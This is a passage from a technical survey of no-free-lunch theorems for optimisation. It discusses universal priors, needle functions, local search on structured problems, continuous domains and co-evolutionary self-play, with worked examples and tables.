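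On the machines that define this prior, no complete program is the beginning of another, so the sum of $2^{-\text{length}}$ over all programs is at most 1. Each program of at most $\log_2|X|-1$ bits contributes at least $2/|X|$ to this sum, so there are at most $|X|/2$ of them. At least half of the $|X|$ needle functions therefore need a longer program. If there are more than $2^{51}$ inputs, these functions need more than 50 bits, which makes them less probable than the function with its needle at the first input. All needle functions are shuffles of each other, so the prior is not block-uniform.

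With $2^{60}$ inputs, the needle at the first input is more than 500 times as probable as at least half of the others. This distribution is far from block-uniform. But Igel and Toussaint warn in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that breaking the symmetry ensures only the possibility of a "Free Appetizer". Streeter acknowledged a similar gap in the 2003 proof, which did not show that any algorithm beats random search, or that algorithms differ under a measure people would normally use.

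### A free lunch in the number of evaluations

Everitt and colleagues therefore proved a second theorem, for the number of evaluations needed to find the maximum. Their two algorithms begin by evaluating every input except the first one and a few whose positions have no short description. The algorithms differ only if all the values so far are 0, in which case one tries the first input and then one of those few, and the other tries the same two inputs in the opposite order.

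The first input is more likely to have the value 1. A function whose only 1 is there has a short program. A function with a 1 at one of the few inputs, and none among the inputs already evaluated, must have a long program, because the program could be used to find that input's position. On a large enough set of inputs, the algorithm that tries the first input earlier therefore needs fewer evaluations on average. But it saves at most one evaluation, and only after searching almost the whole set.

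A simpler comparison gives a much larger free lunch. Let Sweep try all the inputs in order, and let Postpone use the same order except that it leaves the first input until last. If the first input is not a maximum, Postpone finds a maximum one evaluation sooner than Sweep. If the needle is at the first input, Sweep needs one evaluation and Postpone needs $|X|$. Write $p$ for the probability of that needle function. Sweep's expected advantage is then at least

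$$p\,(|X|-1) - 1.$$

With $p=2^{-50}$ and $2^{60}$ inputs, this is about 1,023 evaluations, and it roughly doubles each time the number of inputs doubles. Some algorithm must therefore also beat random search. Random search without repeats is equivalent to choosing one of the possible orders at random, so its expected time is the average over all fixed orders. Sweep and Postpone are fixed orders with different expected times, so at least one order must be better than the average.

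### Every computable algorithm has a simple worst case

The free lunch is limited because every algorithm does as badly as possible on some functions. For any possible sequence of values, there is a function on which the algorithm produces it, including sequences in which the maximum comes last.

If the algorithm is a computer program, another program can find its worst function. Everitt and colleagues describe a procedure that runs the algorithm on every possible target function and outputs one with the worst score. This could take longer than the age of the universe even for a small set of inputs, but Kolmogorov complexity does not depend on running time. If the score is the number of evaluations, a quicker program can run the algorithm once, answer 0 to each evaluation until only one input remains, and put the needle there.

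Each procedure consists of the algorithm's own program plus a fixed amount of code, so neither its length nor the resulting lower bound on the worst function's probability depends on the number of inputs. If the procedure takes 100 bits, the worst function has a probability of at least $2^{-100}$. On that function, the algorithm evaluates all $|X|$ inputs before it finds the maximum, so its expected number of evaluations is at least $2^{-100}\,|X|$.

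A more complicated search order does not avoid the problem. Even if the order looks random, any program that generates it also helps to specify which input comes last. A longer program for the algorithm lowers the guaranteed probability of its worst function, but never to zero.

The theorem covers other performance measures too, provided a program can tell which of two sequences of values has the worse score. If higher scores are worse, then for every computable algorithm $a$ there is a constant $c_a>0$ such that

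$$M^{\mathbf{m}}(a) \;\ge\; c_a \max_R M(R),$$

where $R$ ranges over the possible sequences. This is useful only if the worst possible score grows as the problem gets larger. Suppose someone can afford 1,000 evaluations, and the score is 1 if they fail to find the maximum and 0 if they succeed. The worst score is always 1, and the theorem says only that the probability of failure is at least $c_a$, which could be $2^{-100}$.

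If higher scores are better, the same inequality guarantees every computable algorithm a fixed share of the best possible score. Everitt and colleagues say that even algorithms designed to do poorly will then perform well, but the guaranteed share may be as small as $2^{-100}$, which is too small to support that claim.

### Needle functions limit all algorithms

The worst-function argument requires a program for the algorithm, so it applies only to computable algorithms. The best possible algorithm for the universal prior is not computable, because the prior is uncomputable. Everitt and colleagues therefore prove another limit, which covers all algorithms.

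A program for a needle function needs $\log_2|X|$ bits for the needle's position (if $|X|$ is a power of 2) and a fixed amount of code. If that code takes 50 bits, every needle function has a probability of at least

$$2^{-(50+\log_2|X|)} = \frac{2^{-50}}{|X|}.$$

This is $2^{-50}$ times the probability it would have if the target function were certain to be a needle function and all positions were equally likely. In that case, as the earlier formula for the expected number of evaluations shows, every algorithm needs $(|X|+1)/2$ evaluations on average. Under the universal prior, the needle functions alone therefore contribute at least

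$$2^{-50}\cdot\frac{|X|+1}{2}$$

to the expected number of evaluations. The general theorem has an unspecified constant, which depends only on the reference machine, in place of $2^{-50}$. The same limit applies to randomised algorithms.

Needle functions occur in practice. A combination lock that opens for one code and gives no feedback about wrong ones is a needle function, and so is a program that checks a password. A prior that penalised slow programs would still include needle functions, because checking whether an input is the needle takes almost no time.

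### How small the free lunch is

The expected number of evaluations grows in proportion to $|X|$, because the lower bound rules out slower growth and no algorithm can need more than $|X|$ evaluations. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the free lunch is "quite small, at least asymptotically", where "small" refers to this growth rate. The gap between two algorithms can still grow without limit, as the comparison of Sweep and Postpone shows.

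The table gives the lower bound for all algorithms if the constant is $2^{-50}$. The last column gives the most that random search can need on average, which is half the number of inputs plus one half. Jansen (2012) proves this upper limit in *Assessment of Randomised Search Heuristics*. The limit applies to any target function, because extra maxima only make the search easier.

| Number of inputs | Expected evaluations for any algorithm, at least | Expected evaluations for random search, at most |
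|---|---|---|
| $2^{30}$ (about a billion) | 0.0000005 | 537 million |
| $2^{60}$ | 512 | $5.8\times10^{17}$ |
| $2^{100}$ | $5.6\times10^{14}$ | $6.3\times10^{29}$ |

With $2^{30}$ inputs, the bound is uninformative, since every search needs at least one evaluation. With $2^{60}$ inputs, it rules out an average below 512 evaluations, but random search could need more than a quadrillion times as many. In general, no algorithm can beat random search by more than a factor of $2^{50}$, the ratio of the last column to the middle one. The theorem therefore allows differences that would matter greatly in practice, though it does not show that any algorithm comes close to this advantage.

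The constant's value is assumed, and a different reference machine could make it much smaller. If the fixed part of the needle program took 100 bits instead of 50, the bound would be vacuous for sets of up to about $2^{101}$ inputs. Everitt and colleagues write that "there is little need to be too gloomy" about their negative results, because the constants are likely to be very small.

But even with small constants, the bound can be impractically large on large sets. A problem with 100 yes-or-no choices has $2^{100}$ inputs, and many search problems have far more. At $2^{100}$ inputs, the bound is already $5.6\times10^{14}$ evaluations, which is too many to carry out if each one is an experiment.

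However, this figure comes entirely from the needle functions, and the bound guarantees them a combined probability of only $2^{-50}$, or about one in a quadrillion. The bound is consistent with an algorithm that finds the maximum of every other function within ten evaluations and still has an expected time in the hundreds of trillions. Someone with a budget of a million evaluations would care more about the probability of success, and the needle argument implies a failure rate of only about $2^{-50}$. Other simple functions may also be hard to search, so the true failure rate could be much higher, but the theorem doesn't show this.

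### The almost-no-free-lunch theorem

*Optimization with Randomized Search Heuristics* (Droste, Jansen and Wegener, 2001) reaches a related conclusion without assuming any problem distribution. Its almost-no-free-lunch theorem shows that for each function an algorithm can optimise efficiently, there are many related functions on which the same algorithm does badly.

Jansen gives a short proof for inputs that are strings of $n$ bits. Suppose $n=60$ and an algorithm makes $2^{20}$ evaluations, or about a million. Grouping the $2^{60}$ inputs by their first 40 bits gives $2^{40}$ groups of $2^{20}$ inputs each. The algorithm can visit at most $2^{20}$ groups in one run, so the probability that it visits a given group, averaged over all groups, is at most $2^{20}/2^{40}=2^{-20}$. At least one group therefore has a probability of at most $2^{-20}$ of being visited.

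We can now change the target function inside that group only, giving one input a value higher than any the function had before and the others any of the old values. Until the algorithm evaluates an input in the group, it obtains the same values as on the original function and so behaves the same way. It therefore misses the new maximum with probability at least $1-2^{-20}$. If the original function had $N$ possible values, there are at least $N^{2^{20}-1}$ ways to make such a change. For inputs of $n$ bits, the same argument works with $2^{n/3}$ evaluations.

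Most of these altered functions contain a million arbitrary values and are far more complicated than the original. But we could also change the value at only one input. Specifying that input takes at most $n$ bits, so in this example the altered function's program needs to be only about 60 bits longer than the original's. Jansen notes that exponentially many of the bad functions are this close to the original in complexity, and that the same holds if complexity means evaluation time or circuit size.

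The theorem does not show how often such functions occur in practice. An engineer tuning an engine has no reason to expect one exact setting, surrounded by mediocre ones, to outperform all others.

Under a universal prior, if the algorithm is deterministic and computable, a program can run it on the original function, find a group that the algorithm never visits and put the new maximum at the first input of that group. This program consists of the original function's program, the algorithm's program and some fixed code, so the altered function's probability is at least a fixed fraction of the original's, however many inputs there are. That fraction could again be as small as $2^{-100}$. The prior therefore always gives some weight to functions that mislead the algorithm, but it may give far more to the functions on which the algorithm succeeds.

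Droste and colleagues conclude that search heuristics rely on some idea of where to look for good points and succeed only on functions that give "the right hints". A function can be simple without giving any such hints.

### Why simplicity is enough for prediction but not for search

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) cites universal learners as evidence that a preference for simplicity is enough to learn from simple data. Rathmanner and Hutter likewise regard Solomonoff's method as proof that general learning is possible if the environment has some structure, even without assuming what kind. Neither conclusion carries over to search, as needle functions show.

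A needle function on a million inputs is 1 at a single input and 0 everywhere else. Predicting 0 for every input therefore produces exactly one error. Finding the 1 takes about 500,000 evaluations on average for a searcher who knows the function has this form but has no information about where the 1 is.

The guarantees for prediction and search also depend differently on complexity. If a function has a program of $k$ bits, a Solomonoff predictor that receives its values one at a time makes at most about $k$ wrong guesses. We can use the same program to calculate all the values and pick out the highest, so we can describe the position of the maximum in about $k+c$ bits, for some constant $c$. At most $2^{k+c}$ inputs have descriptions that short, so a search that tried inputs in order of complexity would find the maximum within $2^{k+c}$ evaluations.

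With ten more bits of complexity, a predictor can therefore make about ten more mistakes, but the upper bound on the number of points a search must check grows by a factor of 1,024. For needle functions, the search itself grows this much, not only the bound, because adding ten bits to the needle's position gives 1,024 times as many places to look.

In *Optima and Simplicity in Nature*, Dingle (2022) uses the same bound on the complexity of the maximum to explain why simple and symmetrical shapes are common in nature. A sphere, for example, has the smallest surface area for a given volume. If a physical process minimises or maximises a quantity defined by a short formula, the resulting shape must also have a short description. Dingle adds that such a shape need not look simple to people, because a short program can generate output that looks random, but thinks that physical laws rarely produce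 this kind of output.

This suggests that trying simple candidates first is one source of a free lunch in practice. Dingle also argues that a shape that is best for one simple function is more likely than an arbitrary shape to be best or nearly best for another. But the bound applies equally to the worst candidate, because reversing a function's sign makes its best shape its worst, and the shape is just as simple as before.

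The advice also fails when the function is complicated. In Dingle's example, an employer assigns $n$ people to $n$ jobs, using a table of how well each person suits each job. With 100 people the table has 10,000 entries, and if these have no pattern, describing the function takes at least thousands of bits. Any of the roughly $2^{525}$ possible assignments can be described in little more than 525 bits, so the bound gives no reason to expect the best one to be simple. Needle functions are an intermediate case. They are much simpler than typical functions, but their descriptions can include an arbitrary position, so the maximum can be anywhere.

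Both the guarantee for prediction and the limit on search come from dominance, the fixed share that a universal prior gives to every computable distribution. If this share is $2^{-50}$, a predictor's extra log loss is at most 50 bits in total. Optimisation is scored by the number of evaluations rather than a logarithm, so the share remains a factor of $2^{-50}$. The prior also gives a share to distributions on which every algorithm is slow, and this share sets a minimum on the expected search time.

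Search is also active, which Lattimore and Hutter give as the reason optimisation is more complicated than classification. A predictor receives the next value whatever it predicted, but a search algorithm receives only the values of the inputs it chooses to evaluate, and the most informative input may not be the one most likely to maximise the function.

For example, suppose one of eight inputs has the value 9 and the other seven have the value 0. A ninth input, the signpost, has a value from 1 to 8 that shows which of the eight is the maximum. Searching the eight directly takes 4.5 evaluations on average, but reading the signpost first always takes two. With only two inputs, direct search takes 1.5 evaluations on average, so reading the signpost first, which still takes two, is slower. Everitt and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between exploration and exploitation. They add that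 an algorithm has less time to benefit from what it has learned in a finite search than in an endless sequence of predictions.

A function can be complicated and still easy to search. Jansen considers functions of $n$ on-or-off choices in which each choice and each pair of choices adds a certain amount to the total. With 60 choices there are 1,831 coefficients, including a constant. If each is an arbitrary 32-bit number, the function takes about 58,600 bits to describe. To find the coefficients, an algorithm can evaluate the input with every choice off, then the inputs with one choice on, then those with two on, subtracting the amounts already found. These 1,831 evaluations determine the whole function, so the algorithm can calculate where the maximum is and confirm it with one more evaluation.

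That calculation may take a very long time because the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves all its instances efficiently. But only evaluations count here, and 1,832 are enough. A needle function on the same $2^{60}$ inputs takes little more than 60 bits plus some fixed code to describe, but finding the needle takes about $5.8\times10^{17}$ evaluations on average if it is equally likely to be anywhere. Everitt and colleagues conclude that Kolmogorov complexity alone cannot measure how hard a function is to optimise, and that the theory needs a different criterion, which they leave to future research.

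## Optimisation when problems have known structure

If a target function on 1,000 points in a row rises to a single peak and then falls, Fibonacci search finds the peak with at most 15 evaluations. If the other values carried no information about the peak's position, and the peak were equally likely to be at any point, every algorithm that avoids repeats would need 500.5 evaluations on average. For a million points, Fibonacci search needs at most 29 evaluations, whereas under a universal prior the expected number grows in proportion to the number of points.

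### What a single peak allows

Fibonacci search compares the values at pairs of points. On 1,000 points, it starts with points 610 and 987. If 987 has the higher value, the peak must be to the right of 610, leaving 390 points. If 610 has the higher value, the peak must be to the left of 987, leaving 986 points. In that case the search evaluates point 377 and compares it with point 610, whose value it already has. Each further comparison needs only one new evaluation and removes at least about 38% of the remaining points, until very few are left.

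The numbers 377, 610 and 987 are consecutive Fibonacci numbers, each the sum of the two before it. This spacing puts the point left over from one comparison in the right place for the next. If $F_k$ is the $k$th Fibonacci number, $k$ evaluations are enough for $F_{k+2}-1$ points, which is 986 points for 14 evaluations and 1,596 for 15.

Other methods gain less from the same assumption. Whitley, Garrett and Watson, in *Quad Search and Hybrid Genetic Algorithms*, give limits for two of them, applied here to 1,024 points, each labelled with ten bits. The two methods are their own Quad Search and a bit climber, which uses a Gray code (a labelling in which adjacent points differ in a single bit) and changes one bit of the label at a time.

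| Method | Evaluations to find a single peak |
|---|---|
| Fibonacci search | at most 15 |
| Quad Search | at most 22 |
| Bit climber with a Gray code | fewer than 200 |
| Hill climber that moves one point at a time | about 335 on average |
| Random search | 500.5 on average |

The average for the hill climber assumes that its starting point and the peak are each equally likely to be anywhere. Random search gains nothing from this structure because it ignores the values it obtains. Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez (2024), in *When is local search both effective and efficient?*, distinguish whether a local search ends at a good peak from how long it takes to get there. If there is only one peak, any method that keeps climbing will reach it, but the time it takes still depends on the method.

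Fibonacci search has no advantage either without the assumption that the function has a single peak. If we shuffle the function's values at random, 15 evaluations have at most a 1.5% chance of finding the maximum, whichever algorithm chooses them. The assumption is also very strong. If all 1,000 values are different, each value except the highest can go on either side of the peak, so $2^{999}$ arrangements have a single peak, or about one in $10^{2267}$ of all possible arrangements.

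An assumption can also rule out many functions without suggesting an algorithm. McDermott notes that if no function in a set has a particular number of local optima, the set is not closed under permutation. Knowing that a function does not have exactly seven peaks therefore allows a free lunch in principle, but it is hard to see how an algorithm could use this.

If the single-peak assumption is wrong, Fibonacci search may return the wrong answer with no sign of an error. Suppose we add one isolated point that is higher than the peak and equally likely to be anywhere. The search misses it at least 98.5% of the time and returns the old peak as the maximum. McDermott describes a deliberately misleading function, made by swapping the values of the best and worst points. On a single-peaked function the worst point is at one end of the row, so the maximum moves there while most comparisons still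 lead towards the old peak. An algorithm that chose the worst neighbours would do better. This function is almost as simple as the original, like the altered functions in the almost-no-free-lunch theorem, but McDermott doubts that such functions often arise in practice.

A cautious searcher could run Fibonacci search first and then evaluate all the remaining points. If the assumption is wrong, this takes at most 15 more evaluations than checking the points in order from the start. But the searcher can no longer stop after 15 evaluations, and much of the assumption's practical value comes from being able to stop then.

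### Searching near good points

Most functions have more than one peak, but good points may still be close together. In 2001, Christensen and Oppacher proposed the submedian-seeker, an algorithm for minimisation designed to visit as many points as possible with values below the median. *Subthreshold-seeking local search* (Whitley and Rowe, 2006) studied a simpler and more general version, the subthreshold-seeker, which can use any threshold up to the median.

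The subthreshold-seeker evaluates random points until it finds one below the threshold. It then evaluates that point's neighbours, and the neighbours of any of those below the threshold, until it has covered the whole valley and returns to random points. Jiang and Chen (2011), in *Free lunches on the discrete Lipschitz class*, report that Whitley and Rowe proved that the subthreshold-seeker beats random search on uniformly sampled polynomials of one variable, under certain conditions and with the right threshold known in advance. The performance measure is the number of points below the threshold that the algorithm visits within a fixed number of evaluations.

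For example, suppose a row of 1,000 points has 100 good ones, meaning points below the threshold, in five separate valleys of 20. Random search finds a good point about once in every ten evaluations. The subthreshold-seeker also needs about ten evaluations to find its first good point, but it then evaluates the other 19 in that valley and one bad point just beyond each edge. After about 31 evaluations it has found 20 good points, compared with about three for random search.

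If the 100 good points are isolated instead, the subthreshold-seeker wastes two evaluations on neighbours each time it finds one. It then needs about 12 evaluations per good point at first, slightly more than random search. On randomly shuffled values the two methods perform equally well, as the no-free-lunch theorem requires. Some good points are then next to each other by chance, so the valley around a good point contains about 1.2 good points on average, which is just enough to make up for the evaluations wasted at its edges.

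It is therefore enough to assume that good points are next to each other more often than chance would produce, which is a much weaker assumption than a single peak. McDermott describes a related property, locality, where neighbours have more similar values on average than two points chosen at random. Wallace (2021), in *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search*, identifies other properties of problems and neighbourhoods that make local search better than blind search.

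The choice of neighbours is also part of the method. Whitley, Bush and Rowe found in *Subthreshold-Seeking Behavior and Robust Local Search* that a bit climber using a Gray code can spend more of its evaluations below the threshold if each input has more bits. The extra bits add neighbours very close to the current point, which are likely to have similar values. But higher precision can reduce exploration, so the algorithm may stay in one valley and miss a better one.

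### Functions with limited slope

Jiang and Chen limit how much a function can change between neighbours. A function is in their discrete Lipschitz class if, for some fixed $K$,

$$|f(u)-f(v)| \le K \quad\text{for all neighbours } u \text{ and } v.$$

Travelling salesman problems meet this condition if we count two tours as neighbours when they differ in only two legs. Suppose there are 100 cities and no leg is longer than 50 km. A tour can be up to 5,000 km long, but replacing two legs changes its length by at most 100 km.

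If the values can range over more than $K$, Jiang and Chen prove that the class is closed under permutation only when every two inputs are neighbours. For example, with $K=1$, neighbouring values can differ by at most 1. Three points in a row can then have the values 0, 1, 2, but not the shuffled values 0, 2, 1, because 0 would be next to 2. A uniform distribution over the class therefore allows a free lunch whenever some two inputs are not neighbours.

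They then prove that the subthreshold-seeker does at least as well as random search on every function in the class, if its threshold is low enough. Suppose $K=100$ and a point counts as good if its value is at most 3,000. If the algorithm explores only around points with values of at most 2,900, every neighbour it tries is good, so it no longer wastes evaluations at the edges of valleys. If the function has a point at or below 2,900 and another above 3,000, the algorithm finds strictly more good points in expectation than random search does, for every budget from two evaluations to one less than the number of inputs.

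This guarantee requires some knowledge of the function's values, as well as its slope, to decide how low to set the threshold. It also covers only the number of good points, not the time to find the best one. Jiang and Chen chose this measure partly because the time to find the optimum is very difficult to analyse on a broad class of functions.

The two measures can rank algorithms differently. Suppose 1,000 points in a row include a valley of 400 good points and, far away, a dip of three good points with the minimum in the middle. The dip is so narrow that only the minimum is below the algorithm's threshold. The subthreshold-seeker will almost certainly find the wide valley first and evaluate all of it, then have to find the minimum by random search among the remaining 600 or so points. It needs about 700 evaluations in total on average, compared with 500.5 for random search, even though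 it has found more good points throughout. These values satisfy all of Jiang and Chen's conditions with $K=100$: 3,000 outside the valley and the dip, 2,950 at the valley's two ends and 2,870 inside it, and 2,940, 2,850 and 2,940 in the dip. Here a point counts as good if its value is below 3,000, and the algorithm's threshold is 2,899.

Jiang and Chen also ran an experiment measuring the time to find the minimum. For each of three sizes, they drew 2,050 functions uniformly from the class, with the points in a row and $K=100$. The number of possible values equalled the number of points. Each algorithm ran 50 times on each function. The best version of the subthreshold-seeker began with 100 random points and set its threshold one standard deviation below the mean of their values.

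| Number of points | Subthreshold-seeker, mean evaluations | Random search, mean evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 918 | 4,972 |
| 100,000 | 8,096 | 49,725 |
| 1,000,000 | 80,323 | 496,912 |

This version's average time was at least 20% lower than random search's on every function. But it still needed about ten times as many evaluations when the number of points grew tenfold. Limited slope made the search five to six times faster here, whereas searching a million points with a single peak takes 29 evaluations.

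Even this gain depends on the distribution within the class. Jiang and Chen sample functions uniformly, which is itself an assumption, though they describe it as unbiased. It produces functions that rise and fall in small random steps, so low points tend to be close together. The class also contains needle-like functions, with the value $K$ everywhere except for a single 0. If the 0 is equally likely to be in any position, no algorithm beats random search on these functions. If $K$ is as large as the whole range of values, the class contains every function and the free lunch disappears.

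A method that uses $K$ directly could gain more speed. For example, if $K=100$, the best value so far is 200 and a new point has the value 5,000, then no point within 48 steps of that point can be below 200, so the search can skip them all. But if the function can actually change by 150 per step, the search may skip the minimum. The subthreshold-seeker in the experiment never used $K$, so it gave up some speed but could not make this mistake.

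### The dispute over continuous domains

Limited slope is a discrete version of a property that many functions of real numbers have. In *Continuous lunches are free plus the design of optimal optimization algorithms* (2010), Anne Auger and Olivier Teytaud concluded that no-free-lunch theorems do not hold when the input can be any real number. McDermott reports that Rowe and colleagues rejected this conclusion and attributed it to the use of probability, which is difficult to extend to continuous domains. They proved a version of the theorem that does not use probability.

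In *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the Continuum*, Alabert, Caballero and colleagues (2014) give two sets of assumptions about random functions on the interval from 0 to 1 under which all algorithms perform equally well. In the first, the function's value at each input is drawn independently from the same distribution. In the second, the function is constant and only its value is random.

Auger and Teytaud's assumptions exclude both cases, the first by requiring measurability, a technical condition that, among other things, makes it possible to define the average of a bounded random function over an interval. Independent draws fail this condition unless they are all the same. If the values at all inputs were independent, their random differences would cancel out, and their average over any interval, however short, would equal their mean. But a measurable function with the same average over every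 interval must have that value almost everywhere, so its values could not vary randomly. Auger and Teytaud exclude constant functions by also requiring a "proper median", a condition that Alabert and colleagues consider somewhat artificial.

Alabert and colleagues drop this second condition. They prove that if a random function is measurable and its values have finite variance, and all algorithms tie under every performance measure, then its values at any two inputs are equal with probability 1. In their proof, the tie implies that the correlation between the function's values is the same for every pair of different inputs, however close. But shifting the graph of a measurable function by a tiny distance changes it very little on average, so the correlation must approach 1 for very close inputs. It must therefore be 1 for every pair.

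This result still allows needle-in-a-haystack functions. Suppose a function is 0 everywhere except at one real number, chosen uniformly between 0 and 1, where it is 1. At any particular input, the value is 0 with probability 1, so the random function counts as constant in the theorem's sense. No algorithm has a positive probability of finding the needle in a finite number of evaluations, so all algorithms perform equally well. Alabert and colleagues note that requiring the functions to be continuous rules out this case, because a continuous random function that meets the theorem's condition is constant everywhere with probability 1.

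The two sides reach different conclusions because Rowe and colleagues consider sets of functions, while Auger and Teytaud consider measurable distributions over functions. The set of all functions on an interval is closed under shuffling, but no measurable distribution over those functions makes the values at different inputs independent noise. On a finite grid, independent noise is an ordinary distribution. The free lunch in the continuum therefore comes from excluding this kind of noise, rather than from the number of inputs.

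McDermott leaves the dispute open, partly because computers work with a finite set of numbers in practice. Alabert and colleagues reply that arbitrary-precision calculations are now common. But even if they are right, their theorem implies only that some algorithms differ under some performance measure. They point out that the theorem may not hold if we care only about the best value found so far, because all algorithms could then tie on other random functions too.

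A large gain in a continuous domain requires a more specific assumption. Yang (2012), in *Free Lunch or No Free Lunch*, reports that Auger and Teytaud gave an algorithm that finds the minimum of a two-dimensional sphere function in four steps. The value of such a function is the squared distance from an unknown centre $(c_1,c_2)$, and simple algebra shows why four evaluations are enough. Evaluate the function at $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Then

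$$c_1=\frac{f(0,0)-f(1,0)+1}{2},\qquad c_2=\frac{f(0,0)-f(0,1)+1}{2}.$$

If the three values are 34, 29 and 25, the centre is $(3,5)$, and a fourth evaluation there returns 0. This works because we know the function's formula except for the centre's two coordinates. Knowing only that the function is continuous would not be enough. If the true function is twice the squared distance from $(3,5)$, the same calculation puts the centre at $(5.5,9.5)$. The fourth evaluation then returns 53 instead of 0, so we can at least detect the mistake.

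### An experiment with 24 search orders

In *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization*, Sroka (2026) tested the theorem on all 16 functions from four inputs to two possible values. Each of the 24 algorithms evaluates the inputs in a different fixed order. The score depends on how many evaluations an algorithm needs to find a 0, and ranges from 1 if the first succeeds to 0 if it needs all four. The function with no 0 counts as four evaluations. As the theorem predicts, every order had the same total of 30 evaluations over the 16 functions and the same mean score of 0.71.

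Sroka then made two new sets of 14 functions by adding and subtracting the original ones. The mean score was about 0.33 lower in both, and a statistical test gave a probability of about $4\times10^{-44}$ for differences this large if the sets were really equal. Sroka takes this as evidence of local violations of the theorem, but the test compares the average scores of the three sets, not those of the 24 orders. At most, it shows that some sets are harder to search than others, which the theorem allows.

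The new scores are also inconsistent. Nearly all the listed sums and differences are identical to the functions they are supposed to replace, so any search order must score the same on them as before. For instance, subtracting 0100 from 1100 gives 1000, which was already in that place in the original set. Yet Sroka reports that one order needs three evaluations on the sum of 0010 and 1001 but four on 1011, which is the same function. That order needs one evaluation on 0010 and two on 1001, so Sroka appears to have added the evaluation counts instead of searching the combined function. The paper also contradicts itself on whether the new sets are closed under permutation.

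Sroka also sampled functions on larger domains, with a budget of four evaluations. With 30 inputs, the gap between the best and worst of ten orders was 22 to 30 percentage points. But Sroka sampled only 50 functions, about 17 of each of three types. If scores vary as much between functions as they did in the four-input experiment, ten equally good orders tested on 17 functions would show a gap of about 26 points by chance. With 100 inputs, Sroka tested three orders on one function of each type, which is too few to estimate that type's average.

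## Self-play and co-evolution

In self-play, a program learns a game by playing both sides, then picks one strategy to use against an outside opponent. Wolpert and Macready, in *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* (2005), proved that some ways of doing this beat others even if every possible game counts equally. Their 1997 theorem for ordinary search rules out such differences only when the score depends solely on values the search has already obtained. The score of a strategy from self-play also depends on replies that it never met in training.

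Self-play is a form of co-evolution, in which candidates get their scores from contests with each other or with tests that change alongside them.

### Training games and the champion

Suppose a player can choose among several moves, and the opponent can answer each one with any of several replies. A move can be a complete strategy for draughts, and a reply can be a complete plan for playing against it. The target function gives the player's payoff $f(x,y)$ for each move $x$ and reply $y$. In each training game, the program chooses both the move and the reply and sees the payoff. It never plays the same pair twice.

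A self-play method has two parts. Its search rule uses the results so far to choose the next training game. After the last one, its champion rule uses the whole record to choose a single move, the champion. Wolpert and Macready score the champion by its worst payoff against any reply:

$$g(x)=\min_y f(x,y).$$

This assumes an opponent who knows the game perfectly. A program also can't easily be sure of a good score. With ten moves and ten replies to each, it could play 90 of the 100 possible games and still leave one reply to each move untested. Any of those ten untested replies could give the lowest possible payoff.

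### Two moves and two replies

Wolpert and Macready's example has two moves, two replies and two possible payoffs, 1/2 and 1. The four pairs of move and reply give 16 possible payoff functions, all equally likely. Suppose the program has tried reply 2 against each move, and the payoff was 1/2 for move 1 and 1 for move 2. Four functions fit these results, because the payoffs for reply 1 against each move are still unknown.

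| Payoff of move 1 against reply 1 | Payoff of move 2 against reply 1 | Worst payoff of move 1 | Worst payoff of move 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

Move 2 has an expected worst payoff of 3/4, and move 1 has 1/2. The same calculation works for the other possible results of the two games. Averaged over all 16 functions, a champion rule that picks the move with the higher observed payoff scores 11/16, and a rule that picks the move with the lower observed payoff scores 9/16. A rule that ignores the results scores 10/16.

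So there is a free lunch under the uniform distribution, but not yet a very surprising one, because an ordinary search algorithm that had to return one input at the end would also do badly if it returned the worst it had found. A more interesting comparison keeps the champion rule fixed and changes only the search rule. All algorithms that avoid repeats would then tie in ordinary search, but they do not in self-play. If the program spends its two games on both replies to move 1, it learns that move's worst payoff exactly. It keeps move 1 if that payoff is 1, which happens a quarter of the time, and otherwise takes move 2, whose expected worst payoff is 5/8. The average is 23/32, slightly better than the 22/32 from testing each move once.

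### Testing one move thoroughly or many moves once

The gap is clearer with ten moves, ten possible replies to each, and payoffs drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Without training, every move has an expected worst payoff of 1/11, or about 0.091, because ten random points divide the interval into eleven pieces of equal average length. The comparison case allows ten training games.

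A deep search tests all ten replies to move 1. If the lowest payoff is above 1/11, the program chooses move 1, and otherwise it chooses a move it has not tested. All ten payoffs are above 1/11 with probability $(10/11)^{10}$, or about 39%, and the lowest of them then averages 0.174. The expected score is

$$\frac{1}{11}+\frac{1}{11}\left(\frac{10}{11}\right)^{11}\approx 0.123.$$

A broad search tests one reply to each of the ten moves and chooses the move with the highest payoff, which averages about 0.91. But the chosen move, the champion, still has nine untested replies, and the lowest of nine random payoffs averages only 1/10. The champion's expected score is just under 0.100 because the search has removed only one of the ten replies that could have gone badly.

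As the number of moves and replies grows, the deep search's score approaches $1+1/e$ (about 1.37) times the score without training, while the broad search's advantage shrinks to zero. But both scores become tiny. With a thousand moves, a thousand replies and a thousand training games, the deep search has an expected worst payoff of about 0.0014, compared with 0.0010 for no training. A uniform average therefore does little to explain why self-play has worked so well in chess or Go.

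The deep search also wastes games. As soon as one reply to move 1 gives a payoff below 1/11, the program will not choose that move, so it could use its remaining games on another. This would free about 3.2 of the ten games on average. Wolpert and Macready make a similar point about moves that one bad reply has already shown to be worse than a fully tested move.

### Why the ordinary theorem does not apply

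Wolpert and Macready explain that a uniform average over payoff functions is not a uniform average over worst payoffs. In the small example, nine of the 16 functions give both moves a worst payoff of 1/2, and only one gives both a worst payoff of 1.

That is true, but it cannot explain the free lunch. Three functions give the worst payoffs (1/2, 1) and three give (1, 1/2), so swapping the moves leaves the distribution unchanged. The same holds in larger games, because swapping two moves along with all their replies produces an equally likely payoff function. The worst payoffs therefore have a block-uniform distribution. If a program could observe a move's worst payoff in a single evaluation, Igel and Toussaint's theorem would apply and every search rule would do equally well.

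The training record does not determine the score. In the table above, the same two results are compatible with a worst payoff of either 1/2 or 1 for move 2. The deep and broad searches obtain every sequence of ten payoffs equally often, as the ordinary theorem requires. But the deep search's ten payoffs are all for one move and determine that move's score exactly, while the broad search's are for ten different moves and determine none of the scores.

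Under the uniform distribution, the games a program has played carry no information about the games it has not played, so training involves no generalisation. Training helps only because the games already played include some that count towards the champion's score.

### Better on average, not on every problem

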